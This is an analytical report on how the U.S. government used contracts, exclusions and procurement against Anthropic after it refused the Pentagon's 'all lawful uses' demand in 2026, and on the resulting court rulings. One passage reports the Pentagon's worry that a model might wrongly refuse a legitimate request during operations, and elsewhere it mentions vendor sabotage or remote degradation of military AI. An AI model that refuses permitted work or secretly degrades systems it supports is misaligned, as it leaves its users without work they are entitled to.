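# Federal leverage over frontier AI companies that refuse government demands

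## What a president can grant or withhold, and how to tell punishment from policy

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which is part of the rocket company SpaceX. The federal government buys their models, licenses exports of advanced chips and software, controls land and permits that data centers may need, and polices mergers. Congress created these powers for ordinary public purposes, but an administration can also use them to penalize companies that refuse its demands.

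That possibility became an actual dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic refused a contract term allowing the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. The term would have prevented Anthropic from forbidding any legal use, and the company wanted to keep its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic nonetheless completed a record share offering in November. It is much less clear whether a company with more at stake in Washington could have held out as well.

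### Where federal decisions touch an AI company

Most of these companies' customers are private, but many also sell to the government and avoid tools they cannot use on government work. The companies' chips come mainly from American designers and Taiwanese factories. Installing the chips in a U.S. data center requires no export license (the Commerce Department's permission to send a controlled item abroad), but installing them overseas usually does. Export control law can also cover the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, including an employee.

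A large data center can draw hundreds of megawatts, and utilities and state regulators largely decide how much electricity it gets. Federal agencies regulate interstate transmission, however, and may have to approve construction in wetlands or on public land. To raise capital by selling shares to the public, a company must first have its registration with the Securities and Exchange Commission take effect. Large acquisitions go through merger review.

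The government's freedom to act depends on its role. It has the most freedom as a buyer, because nobody has a general right to sell to it. As a licensor, it controls transactions that are prohibited without its approval, so an official can stop one merely by not answering. As a landowner, it has wide discretion over what it leases, but as a permitting authority it has to apply criteria that Congress or an agency set beforehand. As a law enforcer, it can block a merger only by persuading a court or, in some Federal Trade Commission cases, an administrative tribunal. The investigation that comes first takes up the company's time and can frighten investors, even if no lawsuit follows.

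Congress gave most of these powers to named officials, and a president normally exercises them by directing those officials.

| Power and role | What the government grants or withholds | Who signs | Main statute | How fast it acts | Which court reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts (buyer) | Award, renewal or continuation of a purchase | Contracting officer | Titles 10 and 41 of the U.S. Code, with the Federal Acquisition Regulation | Termination can take effect on written notice | Court of Federal Claims or a contract appeals board; district court for constitutional claims |
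| Section 3252 exclusion (buyer) | Access to sensitive Pentagon systems, directly or through contractors | Secretary of Defense or of a military department | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | After written findings and notice to Congress | District court |
| FASCSA exclusion (buyer) | Access to an agency's covered technology purchases, directly or through contractors | Head of the agency | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Normally after notice and 30 days to respond; at once on a finding of urgency | D.C. Circuit |
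| Export license (licensor) | Permission to send chips, software or technology abroad, or release technology to a foreign national | Commerce Department, after consulting other departments | Export Control Reform Act of 2018, 50 U.S.C. 4801 and following | A 90-day target for licenses, often missed; a new restriction can bind on receipt of a letter | District court, on narrow grounds |
| Federal land (landowner) | Leases and rights of way | Energy, Interior or a military department | 42 U.S.C. 7256; 43 U.S.C. 1761; 10 U.S.C. 2667 | Months to years | District court |
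| Environmental permits (permitting authority) | Permission to fill wetlands or emit pollutants | Army Corps of Engineers, Environmental Protection Agency or a state agency | Clean Water Act; Clean Air Act | Weeks to years | District court or court of appeals, depending on the permit |
| Merger review (law enforcer) | A decision not to challenge an acquisition | Justice Department or Federal Trade Commission | 15 U.S.C. 18 and 18a | Usually 30 days at first; many months if the agency demands more documents | District court; court of appeals after a commission ruling |
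| Antitrust investigation (law enforcer) | Freedom from compulsory demands for documents and testimony | Justice Department or Federal Trade Commission | 15 U.S.C. 1312 and 57b-1 | On service of the demand | District court |

The two exclusion powers come from the government's role as a buyer, but they also affect what other companies can buy. The powers overlap. The Pentagon invoked both against Anthropic, and although it lost in court on one designation, the other survived. As the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observed in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government needed to win only once to create risk for everyone who relied on the company's models.

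How quickly a court acts matters nearly as much as how it rules. The Pentagon's FASCSA order against Anthropic took effect in early March 2026. The appeals court declined to suspend it in April and did not rule until September 25, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic remained subject to the exclusion in the meantime.

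### The legal limits

A government agency may prefer one supplier to another for many reasons, including that the other's terms are inconvenient. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California, although she ruled for Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Suppliers may likewise decline to sell to the government. Reason (2026) noted that Barrett Firearms has for years refused to sell to agencies in jurisdictions that bar civilians from owning its large-bore guns, and that Home Depot long avoided federal business because it did not want the paperwork required of federal contractors.

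Formally barring a company differs from not buying its product. Lin relied on a recent appeals court decision about Hesai, which the Pentagon had publicly listed as a "Chinese military company". A label that damages a firm's reputation and removes its right to be considered for contracts takes away an interest that the Constitution's due process clause protects. The government then generally owes the firm notice and a chance to answer, and must provide both before the exclusion unless there is real urgency.

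Courts ordinarily review agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act. A company can ask a court to set aside an action because the agency exceeded its authority, skipped a required procedure or acted in an "arbitrary and capricious" way. An action is arbitrary and capricious if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. The judge usually works from the record that the agency compiled and does not ask whether the decision was wise. An agency that loses can often try again with better reasons. Congress has ruled out this kind of review for most export-control decisions, so an exporter can argue only that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their statutory power.

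Courts also defer to the executive on national security, and the degree of deference can decide a case. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court reviewing the FASCSA order asked only whether the secretary's determination was reasonable and read ambiguity in the statute in the government's favor. Lin agreed that the government was owed deference, but she compared its stated fear with what officials had done. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling supply of essential goods, to make the company provide its models. She did not think that anyone who believed Anthropic might sabotage its software would have wanted to force the company to supply it.

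The First Amendment can also bar an otherwise lawful action because of the reason for it. Keen Umbehr hauled trash for a Kansas county under a contract that either side could end at will. He persistently criticized the county commissioners, and they voted to end the contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects independent contractors from retaliation for their speech, though courts must weigh that protection against the government's interests as a contractor, according to FindLaw's case summary. The Court did not decide whether a bidder with no existing contract could bring the same claim, but the Ninth Circuit has since applied the rule to a refusal to award contracts.

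In a companion case, John Gratzianna said that Northlake, Illinois, had dropped his company from its towing list after he refused to contribute to the mayor's campaign and backed an opponent, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*. The Supreme Court let his suit proceed, holding that a city could not demand political support from a contractor unless it had some justification beyond disliking his politics.

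Both decisions draw on the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, under which the government may not require people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even one it could have denied them outright. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court distinguished between conditions that define what a public program pays for and conditions that use the money to control speech outside the program. Applied to contracts, this means the Pentagon can specify the product it wants but cannot require a contractor to stay silent about Pentagon policy.

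Officials sometimes act through other companies. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressed insurers and banks to cut ties with it because of its gun-rights advocacy. A unanimous Supreme Court let the suit proceed. CBS News reported that Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that officials are barred from "wielding their power selectively to punish or suppress speech", whether directly or through private intermediaries. Vullo had authority over the insurers, and Sperry and Lehmann (2024) concluded in *Vullo and the Dangers of Government Coercion Over Speech* that regulators can use even valid authority to force private firms to do what the regulators could not order. An order telling defense contractors to drop an AI supplier works the same way.

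A company claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government must then show that it *would* have taken the same action without the speech, not merely that it lawfully *could* have. Hostile remarks alone do not decide the case. In a 2026 case brought by a federal employees' union, the Ninth Circuit found that an executive order had a legitimate national-security basis and that the president would have issued it even without the union's speech, regardless of what the accompanying talking points said about the union.

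### Why refusing a term is harder to protect than criticizing the government

Anthropic criticized its customer, as Umbehr did, but it also declined to sell on the customer's terms, and that refusal is harder to protect under a guarantee of free speech. The constitutional scholar Michael Dorf explained why with a hypothetical in *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), on his blog Dorf on Law. A company sells humane traps to the National Park Service on the condition that rangers use them only to relocate wolves and coyotes. The agency asks for a contract permitting any lawful use. The company suspects that the animals will be killed to please ranchers and refuses, and the government penalizes it. Dorf argued that this is plainly retaliation, but for conduct, because the company refused to take part in something it thought wrong. The refusal is not speech, even if the company's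 reasons are principled and it announces them loudly. For this reason, he pointed out, religious objectors to contraceptive coverage, such as the retailer Hobby Lobby, relied mainly on a statute protecting religious exercise, and a company with secular objections has no such statute.

Dorf had two reservations. First, a language model is in some sense built out of expression, so a demand for a custom version might raise a claim that a trap maker could not bring. Second, a company can still win if it proves that officials were really punishing it for its other speech. He thought there was evidence of this in Anthropic's case, since Trump had called the company "woke" and Hegseth had attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric".

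The two courts disagreed on this point. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism had driven the government's measures. The majority of the D.C. Circuit, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), attributed the exclusion it was reviewing to Anthropic's refusal of the contract term and rejected the free-speech claim. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, defended the government's position as a buyer in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argued that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a military that depends on an AI vendor faces operational uncertainty if the vendor keeps control over lawful uses.

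A company that refuses in a private negotiation has a weaker constitutional claim than one that also gives interviews about its refusal, because the first company has little speech to point to. Its better defense is that the statute does not cover what it did. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made that argument in her dissent from the D.C. Circuit's ruling. In her view, Congress had been thinking of sabotage by foreign adversaries. She wrote that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

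### Three questions for each case

Whether an administration used its leverage to punish a refusal is a question of fact, separate from whether the action was lawful, which a court decides. Settling the factual question requires answering three others.

One question is whether the company refused. A company refuses when it rejects a government demand about how its models may be used and maintains that decision after the government objects. A company that never received a demand has not refused, nor has one that complained about a demand but then agreed to it. In cases outside AI, the demand will concern something other than models, but there must still be one.

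A measure is punishment if the government took it because the company refused. Timing is suggestive but weak evidence on its own, since a dispute with a deadline tends to end around the deadline. Officials' own words and a comparison with similar companies that did not refuse are stronger evidence. The strongest evidence is usually a measure that goes well beyond its stated purpose. For example, the Pentagon's need for a model without usage restrictions would explain buying another model, but not telling agencies with no part in national security to permanently stop using the first one.

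A company can lose government revenue directly, and it can lose customers, suppliers, capital or computing capacity indirectly because of what the government did. The indirect losses can be much larger. Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, while the company told Lin's court that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic made that forecast as a litigant and assumed the measures would stay in force, so it needs checking against later results.

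The answers lead to one of three findings. The first is that the government used the power to punish, meaning it acted because of the refusal and imposed more than its stated need required. The second is that it used the power for another stated reason, and the evidence does not show that a refusal drove the decision. The second finding also covers a government buyer that drops a vendor over an essential contract term and takes no further action. The third is that the government had the power but did not use it. These findings do not settle whether an action was legal, because a court can uphold a punitive act under a broad statute or strike down a good-faith one because an official skipped a required step.

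### Threats that no one carries out

A power may influence a company even if no official uses it. A company that expects to lose a license or a merger if it refuses a demand will weigh that loss against what it is being asked to give up. If it yields, the official never has to sign anything, so there is no order to challenge or agency record for a judge to read. The company also has little reason to describe the episode, since it still wants the license.

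The law offers some protection against such threats. *Vullo* built on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which a Rhode Island commission had pressured book distributors to stop carrying titles it found objectionable. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press sees *Bantam Books* as protecting news organizations from official pressure that is often subtle. But someone has to sue and prove what an official said, perhaps in a private meeting.

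On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that unless they accepted "all lawful uses" by 5:00 p.m. on February 27, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act. He carried out only one of these threats. The detailed account of both comes from a sworn declaration that Anthropic's head of policy wrote because the company had refused and gone to court. The government did not dispute it. Had Anthropic signed that Friday, the public would probably have seen a contract announcement. Hegseth also said at the meeting that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. That may be because they had none, or because they could guess what would happen if they raised them, and it is very hard for outsiders to tell which.

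## Defense and civilian contracts: Anthropic's refusal of "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) brings AI systems into military use. On July 14, 2025, CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The government may spend up to the ceiling but is not obliged to spend anything.

Anthropic started ahead of the other three. In June 2024 it announced that it was the first AI company to deploy frontier models on classified government networks, according to Harris and Cho's analysis for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. It entered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies through its cloud partner, Amazon Web Services, the trade publication Nextgov/FCW reported in *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026). Claude became the main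 AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks. It was also part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for organizing military intelligence, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Al Jazeera reported that American forces had used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

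The Pentagon contracts under which Anthropic supplied all this had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). Anthropic was therefore defending existing terms that the Pentagon wanted to change.

The Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses" as general policy. On January 9, 2026, it issued three memoranda on AI, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a speech about them on January 12, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). One memorandum, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, required the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The same memorandum gave officials 180 days, or until July 8, to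 put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under that language, a use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general, not a higher one for machines, according to Defense One (2026).

The rule covered every vendor, so the demand did not begin as a penalty for anything Anthropic had said. But officials may have had Anthropic in mind when they wrote the rule, because the two sides had reportedly been arguing for months by late February and Anthropic's model mattered most on the classified networks.

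### The refusal and the announcements of February 27

Hegseth delivered his ultimatum in person on February 24. Amodei replied publicly two days later, writing that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He gave quite different reasons for the two exceptions.

Anthropic objected to mass domestic surveillance that the law might allow. Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. But the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and he argued that a powerful model could assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and for the whole population. To the extent that this is legal, he wrote, the law has not caught up with the technology. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would therefore not have resolved Anthropic's objection.

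Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved, mostly because current models were too unreliable to run them. The objection could therefore lapse as models improve. Amodei also argued that proper oversight did not yet exist. He accepted the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defense. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability and that the Pentagon had not taken up the offer.

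Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called the request for "all lawful purposes" simple common sense. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, he said the department would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions.

On February 27, President Trump gave agencies six months to phase out Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation the same day and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026). Read literally, that would have covered Amazon and Google, which supply the military and also provide Claude through their clouds. The Pentagon's formal orders in March were narrower. Soon after the president's order, Amodei told CBS News that his company was patriotic and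 had been the first to serve the military in a classified setting, as Fortune (2026) reported.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon argues that elected officials, rather than a vendor, should set the limits on military use of AI. Voters choose the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws on surveillance and armed force, and officers answer through the chain of command to people whom voters can remove. If Anthropic, whose board is unelected, can forbid a military use that Congress has permitted, it is making defense policy. Other vendors could impose different prohibitions, perhaps on nuclear planning or on operations in a particular country, and commanders would have to keep track of every supplier's rules. "Mass" surveillance and "fully" autonomous weapons also have no agreed boundaries, so somebody has to interpret the words, possibly in the middle of an operation.

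Unlike a missile, an AI model can refuse a legitimate request by mistake, because developers train it to turn down certain requests. The buyer cannot easily check for this in advance, so a commander might discover the problem only during a battle, when it is too late. At a hearing in July, Justice Department lawyers argued that AI models are too enormous and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

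Even OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, accepts part of the argument. In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), it wrote that the democratic process should settle many of these questions and that AI companies should help inform the decisions, "not make them alone".

The argument is weaker where it treats "lawful" as a limit set by elected legislators. The Pentagon wrote its main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, and can rewrite it. In June Trump told the department to do so within 90 days. Government lawyers interpret the surveillance statutes, often in secret. A vendor that accepts "all lawful uses" therefore accepts whatever the executive branch later decides is lawful, including uses that the branch's own rules prohibited when the vendor signed.

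Anthropic claimed the power to restrict only the military's use of Claude, and Amodei conceded that the Pentagon was entitled to pick contractors closer to its views. He offered to help with a transition to another contractor and to keep supplying Claude in the meantime. He added that, to his knowledge, the two exceptions had not slowed the military's adoption of the model.

The strength of this reply depends on how easily the buyer can go elsewhere. In February the Pentagon had no comparable substitute on its classified networks, so Anthropic's limits on Claude were, for a while, limits on what the military could do there with a frontier model. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whoever made it. That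 is a good reason to sign up several vendors and to stop buying from one whose terms don't suit. If the Pentagon had done only that, this would be an ordinary disagreement between a customer and a supplier. The democratic argument gives no reason to interfere with Anthropic's sales to anyone else.

### The threat to invoke the Defense Production Act

According to Amodei, the purpose of invoking the Defense Production Act would have been to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept government orders needed for national defense, if they are capable of filling them, and to put those orders ahead of other business. It covers services as well as materials. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

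Commerce Department regulations normally require a supplier to accept these priority orders and bar it from charging more, or imposing different terms, than it would for a comparable ordinary order. The supplier may usually reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment, or if the order is for something the supplier does not supply. Commerce can override these exceptions.

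The Act's reach would have depended on what the Pentagon ordered. The Act could most easily have required Anthropic to keep supplying the existing Claude on the existing terms, but Anthropic was already offering to do that.

Anthropic could have disputed an order for the same model without the usage restrictions by arguing that these restrictions were among its regular terms of sale. The government could have answered that the phrase refers to matters such as price and delivery, and that a supplier cannot use it to keep control over what the military does with the goods.

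An order to retrain Claude so that it no longer declined certain tasks would have been the hardest to defend, since Anthropic did not sell such a model. There is some precedent for using the Act this way. In 2020 Trump used it to direct General Motors to accept orders for ventilators, which the company had not previously sold. But General Motors was already preparing to make them and had no principled objection. Forcing engineers to change how a model responds to requests might also raise the free-speech claim that Dorf thought a trap maker could not bring. No court has decided whether the Act allows the government to order this kind of retraining.

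Amodei called the threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. The threats are partly compatible, since the Pentagon could hold that Claude was valuable but that a private company's control over it was dangerous. It could then remove the danger by either taking that control away or getting rid of Claude. This reasoning holds if the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would openly enforce its terms but, as Judge Lin observed, not if it feared sabotage.

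The Pentagon had this power under the Act but never invoked it. On February 24, the power probably served mainly to make the other penalties look milder.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. OpenAI said the deal prohibited three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two closely resemble the exceptions for which the government had just banned Anthropic. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's, and said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. The Intercept (2026) asked how OpenAI could take over the work with such limits without running into the same trouble.

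Part of the answer is that the principles OpenAI published on July 8, and applied to its existing Pentagon work, are defined more loosely than their headings suggest. On surveillance, OpenAI rules out "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring" inside a country. It also rules out using AI to retaliate against people for exercising their rights, to fabricate evidence, or to infer people's sensitive traits and use them to disadvantage those people. Some of these limits may go further than current law. But the practice that most worried Amodei, buying records in bulk and having a model analyze them, is already largely authorized, so whether OpenAI would object to it depends on what counts as "unconstrained".

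OpenAI's position on weapons is also looser. It requires "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase close to the Pentagon's own wording in Directive 3000.09. A person does not have to approve every action, as long as people make informed decisions about deployment, including what type of target the system may attack, for how long and over what area. If an officer released a group of drones over a defined zone for one hour with instructions to destroy radar sets, the drones would pick and attack their own targets. That is very close to what Amodei meant by a fully autonomous weapon, yet it might satisfy OpenAI's principles. OpenAI does not categorically exclude targeting or offensive operations, although it promises closer scrutiny of systems that automate much of the targeting process. It describes its contractual ban on directing autonomous weapons as consistent with these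 principles, although the ban sounds stricter.

The companies also differ over who decides whether government conduct is lawful. OpenAI wrote in a separate statement on oversight that this judgment belongs to authorized agencies and oversight bodies, which concedes much of what the Pentagon wanted. But OpenAI reserves the right to use contractual restrictions and software that detects misuse, and to narrow, suspend or end a partnership if a government persistently departs from OpenAI's principles. The Pentagon found powers of this kind intolerable when Anthropic held them, yet it kept using OpenAI's models after OpenAI published the principles. OpenAI's limits were still in force in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

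Google and xAI appear to have accepted the standard term. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon would contract only with companies that agreed to "any lawful use", and Harris and Cho reported that by May 1 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. Hegseth had already announced plans to put xAI's Grok on classified and unclassified networks at an event at SpaceX, according to Annett and Giordano. OpenAI agreed to the Pentagon's principle but still negotiated limits around it, so Google and xAI may have kept some limits too.

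Anthropic might have obtained a version of OpenAI's terms if it had kept quiet, but it would have had to give up its objection to surveillance that is legal, which was the objection it cared about. The Pentagon evidently would accept written limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, provided that they mostly followed existing law and let the government judge what was legal. Publicity cannot fully explain Anthropic's treatment, because Hegseth made his threats in a private meeting two days before Amodei published his statement. Anthropic had negotiated for months without getting an acceptable text, while OpenAI was negotiating when the Pentagon was about to lose its main supplier and badly needed another, which must have strengthened OpenAI's bargaining position.

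### How agencies end a contract

An agency can drop a supplier in several ways without accusing it of anything. If a contract includes options for further years, the agency can let them lapse. If the contract sets only a spending ceiling, as the July 2025 agreements did, the agency can stop placing orders. It can also terminate for convenience, which federal contracts normally let the government do. The supplier then recovers its costs and a reasonable profit on the work already done, but not the profit it expected on the rest. A supplier that contests the decision generally has to prove that officials acted in bad faith, and judges presume that they acted in good faith.

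Termination for default is harsher. The agency has to show that the supplier failed to perform, and it can then charge the supplier for the extra cost of a replacement. The finding also stays on the company's record when it bids for later government work. Default termination would have been awkward to use against Anthropic, because the company was enforcing restrictions already in its contracts.

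The government can also remove a company from its shared purchasing channels. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates prices for the whole government and lists approved products on its Multiple Award Schedule. It also runs USAi.gov, where agencies can use AI models from several vendors. In August 2025, GSA arranged for any agency in the three branches of government to use Claude for up to a year for $1, under a program called OneGov (GSA, 2025). An agency can buy a product outside these channels, but it has to arrange the purchase itself.

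Standard clauses have the broadest effect because they also bind companies that have had no dispute with the government. On June 5, 2026, Trump extended the approach of Hegseth's January memorandum in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He directed national-security agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system the military depends on. Agencies must terminate contracts, for convenience or for default, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to NSPM-11's policies. The order also covers subcontractors, so a company cannot avoid it by selling through Palantir or Amazon.

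The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), read this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text deals more directly with technical control, such as remote shutdown or unannounced updates, than with terms of use, and a single refusal is arguably not a "pattern". Agencies may also grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires it, for instance for urgent operations or testing, so Trump left room to keep a vendor that the military could not yet do without. The memorandum makes a future refusal harder for a company to defend in court, because an agency that applies a general rule does not need to mention the company's opinions.

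### The civilian ban

The president's February 27 order went far beyond defense. The same day, GSA removed Anthropic from USAi.gov and the Multiple Award Schedule, and GSA's acquisition chief ended the $1 deal for all three branches of government. Edward Forst, who heads GSA, said the agency was rejecting attempts "to politicize work dedicated to America's national security".

Very little of the affected work involved national security. Roughly 100 Treasury engineers had been writing code with Claude, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. The State Department was removing Claude from a chatbot that thousands of employees used to summarize, draft and translate. The Office of Personnel Management, which had been testing Claude for similar tasks, stopped within days, as did the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration. NASA had two chatbots running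 on an older version of Claude and promised to meet the six-month deadline. The month before, its Jet Propulsion Laboratory had announced that Claude had helped plan a rover's drive on Mars, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). About half of the 20 agency AI inventories that FedScoop examined mentioned Claude or Anthropic, which is almost certainly an undercount.

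The sums were small. The State Department's consular bureau had placed an order for $18,960 in February, and agencies using the OneGov offer paid $1. Most agencies also found substitutes quickly. A Treasury spokesman said that moving to alternatives had "proceeded easily", with engineers switching to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini and trying out Grok. The State Department had built its chatbot on several models, so it could remove one. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) disabled Claude at once, then told staff the shutdown was temporary while it waited for more detailed instructions.

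The ban lasted about a month in practice. On March 26 Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the president's directive, and GSA withdrew its announcement and restored Anthropic to its previous position. TechRadar's *'Orwellian Notion'* reported that employees at HHS and elsewhere received emails telling them they could use Claude again, with their earlier conversations intact. The injunction allowed agencies to return to Claude but did not require it. The Food and Drug Administration had begun moving its internal chatbot from Claude to Gemini because of the ban.

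By the autumn, civilian agencies were buying more. In October, HHS announced that it would award Anthropic a contract without competition, saying that only Claude could meet its needs, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, doubted this because the notice described fairly general chatbot functions. To her, the real reason seemed to be that switching would be inconvenient. HHS then said that the award would be a six-month bridge to a longer-term contract. David Timm, a lawyer who handles contract disputes, pointed out that the department had "muddle[d] through" without Claude during the ban, according to FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions*.

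On October 27 GSA replaced the expiring $1 offer with a 40 percent discount on usage and no minimum purchase, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. GSA had already given OpenAI a comparable deal, with a 50 percent discount for 27 months. According to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*, Anthropic says its government product's weekly users have increased about eightfold since February, a figure that nobody has independently verified.

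Officials imposed the civilian ban to punish Anthropic for its refusal, and the ban went well beyond the military's need for an unrestricted model. Forst identified no fault in Claude. Lin concluded in August that the government had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic". In October, GSA extended its business with the company, even though the dispute with the Pentagon was unresolved and the D.C. Circuit had upheld the Pentagon's own exclusion a month earlier. This supports Lin's conclusion, because if Anthropic's stance on military use had made Claude unsuitable for drafting memos at HHS, it would still have been unsuitable in October.

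### How hard Claude was to replace

The Pentagon took much longer than the Treasury to switch. The day after Hegseth gave the military six months to stop using Anthropic's software, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the military went to war still using it. Pentagon staff used Claude, including Anthropic's Mythos models, "throughout the whole period of the controversy", a person familiar with the matter told the BBC (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

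The BBC's sources included former defense officials and contractors, several of them anonymous. They said analysts used Maven to sort satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data into Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials also used it to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. Neither task breaches Anthropic's two exceptions as long as people review the results and decide what to attack. This fits Amodei's claim that the exceptions had not hindered the military, though officials would probably not publicize a case in which they had.

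The Pentagon began testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models in early March, three days after Hegseth's announcement, to see which ones 25 heavy users preferred, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tech Times. In June the department claimed to have moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other vendors. On September 10 Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", Vincent reported.

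The BBC's sources contradicted him, saying the Pentagon was still using Claude in late September, including for operations against Iran, and describing it as embedded in Maven. Michael was in a position to know, but he had an interest in making the switch look easy while the court case was pending. Some of the disagreement may come from what each side counted, since moving Maven's main functions to a new model does not necessarily remove Claude from every connected tool. Either way, the Pentagon missed its August deadline. It announced on October 5, more than seven months after the ban, that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC the delay showed that such models are "not just plug and play".

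Michael said the change was an improvement. According to him, Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster than ChatGPT or Claude. One official told Vincent that he paid for Claude himself and could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. The official's complaint is weak evidence that the replacement models are worse, because it was mainly about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, where he could not build agents or connect a model to his email.

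Other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newest model while the Pentagon was trying to get rid of the older ones. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a group of "trusted partners" to use Claude Mythos 5, which his department had restricted two weeks earlier. The group included government agencies and major companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026).

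Anthropic's importance to the military did not prevent the ban, and it gave the company little to bargain with afterwards. Amodei had promised on February 26 not to disrupt military operations, so he could no longer threaten to cut off the supply, the one threat that might have worked. The Pentagon could keep using Claude until it was ready to leave. Trump, meanwhile, was on better terms with the company. He met Amodei twice at the White House in the week before the Pentagon announced that it had finished moving off Claude, and called him "great" and "fantastic".

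## The supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic and the two conflicting court rulings

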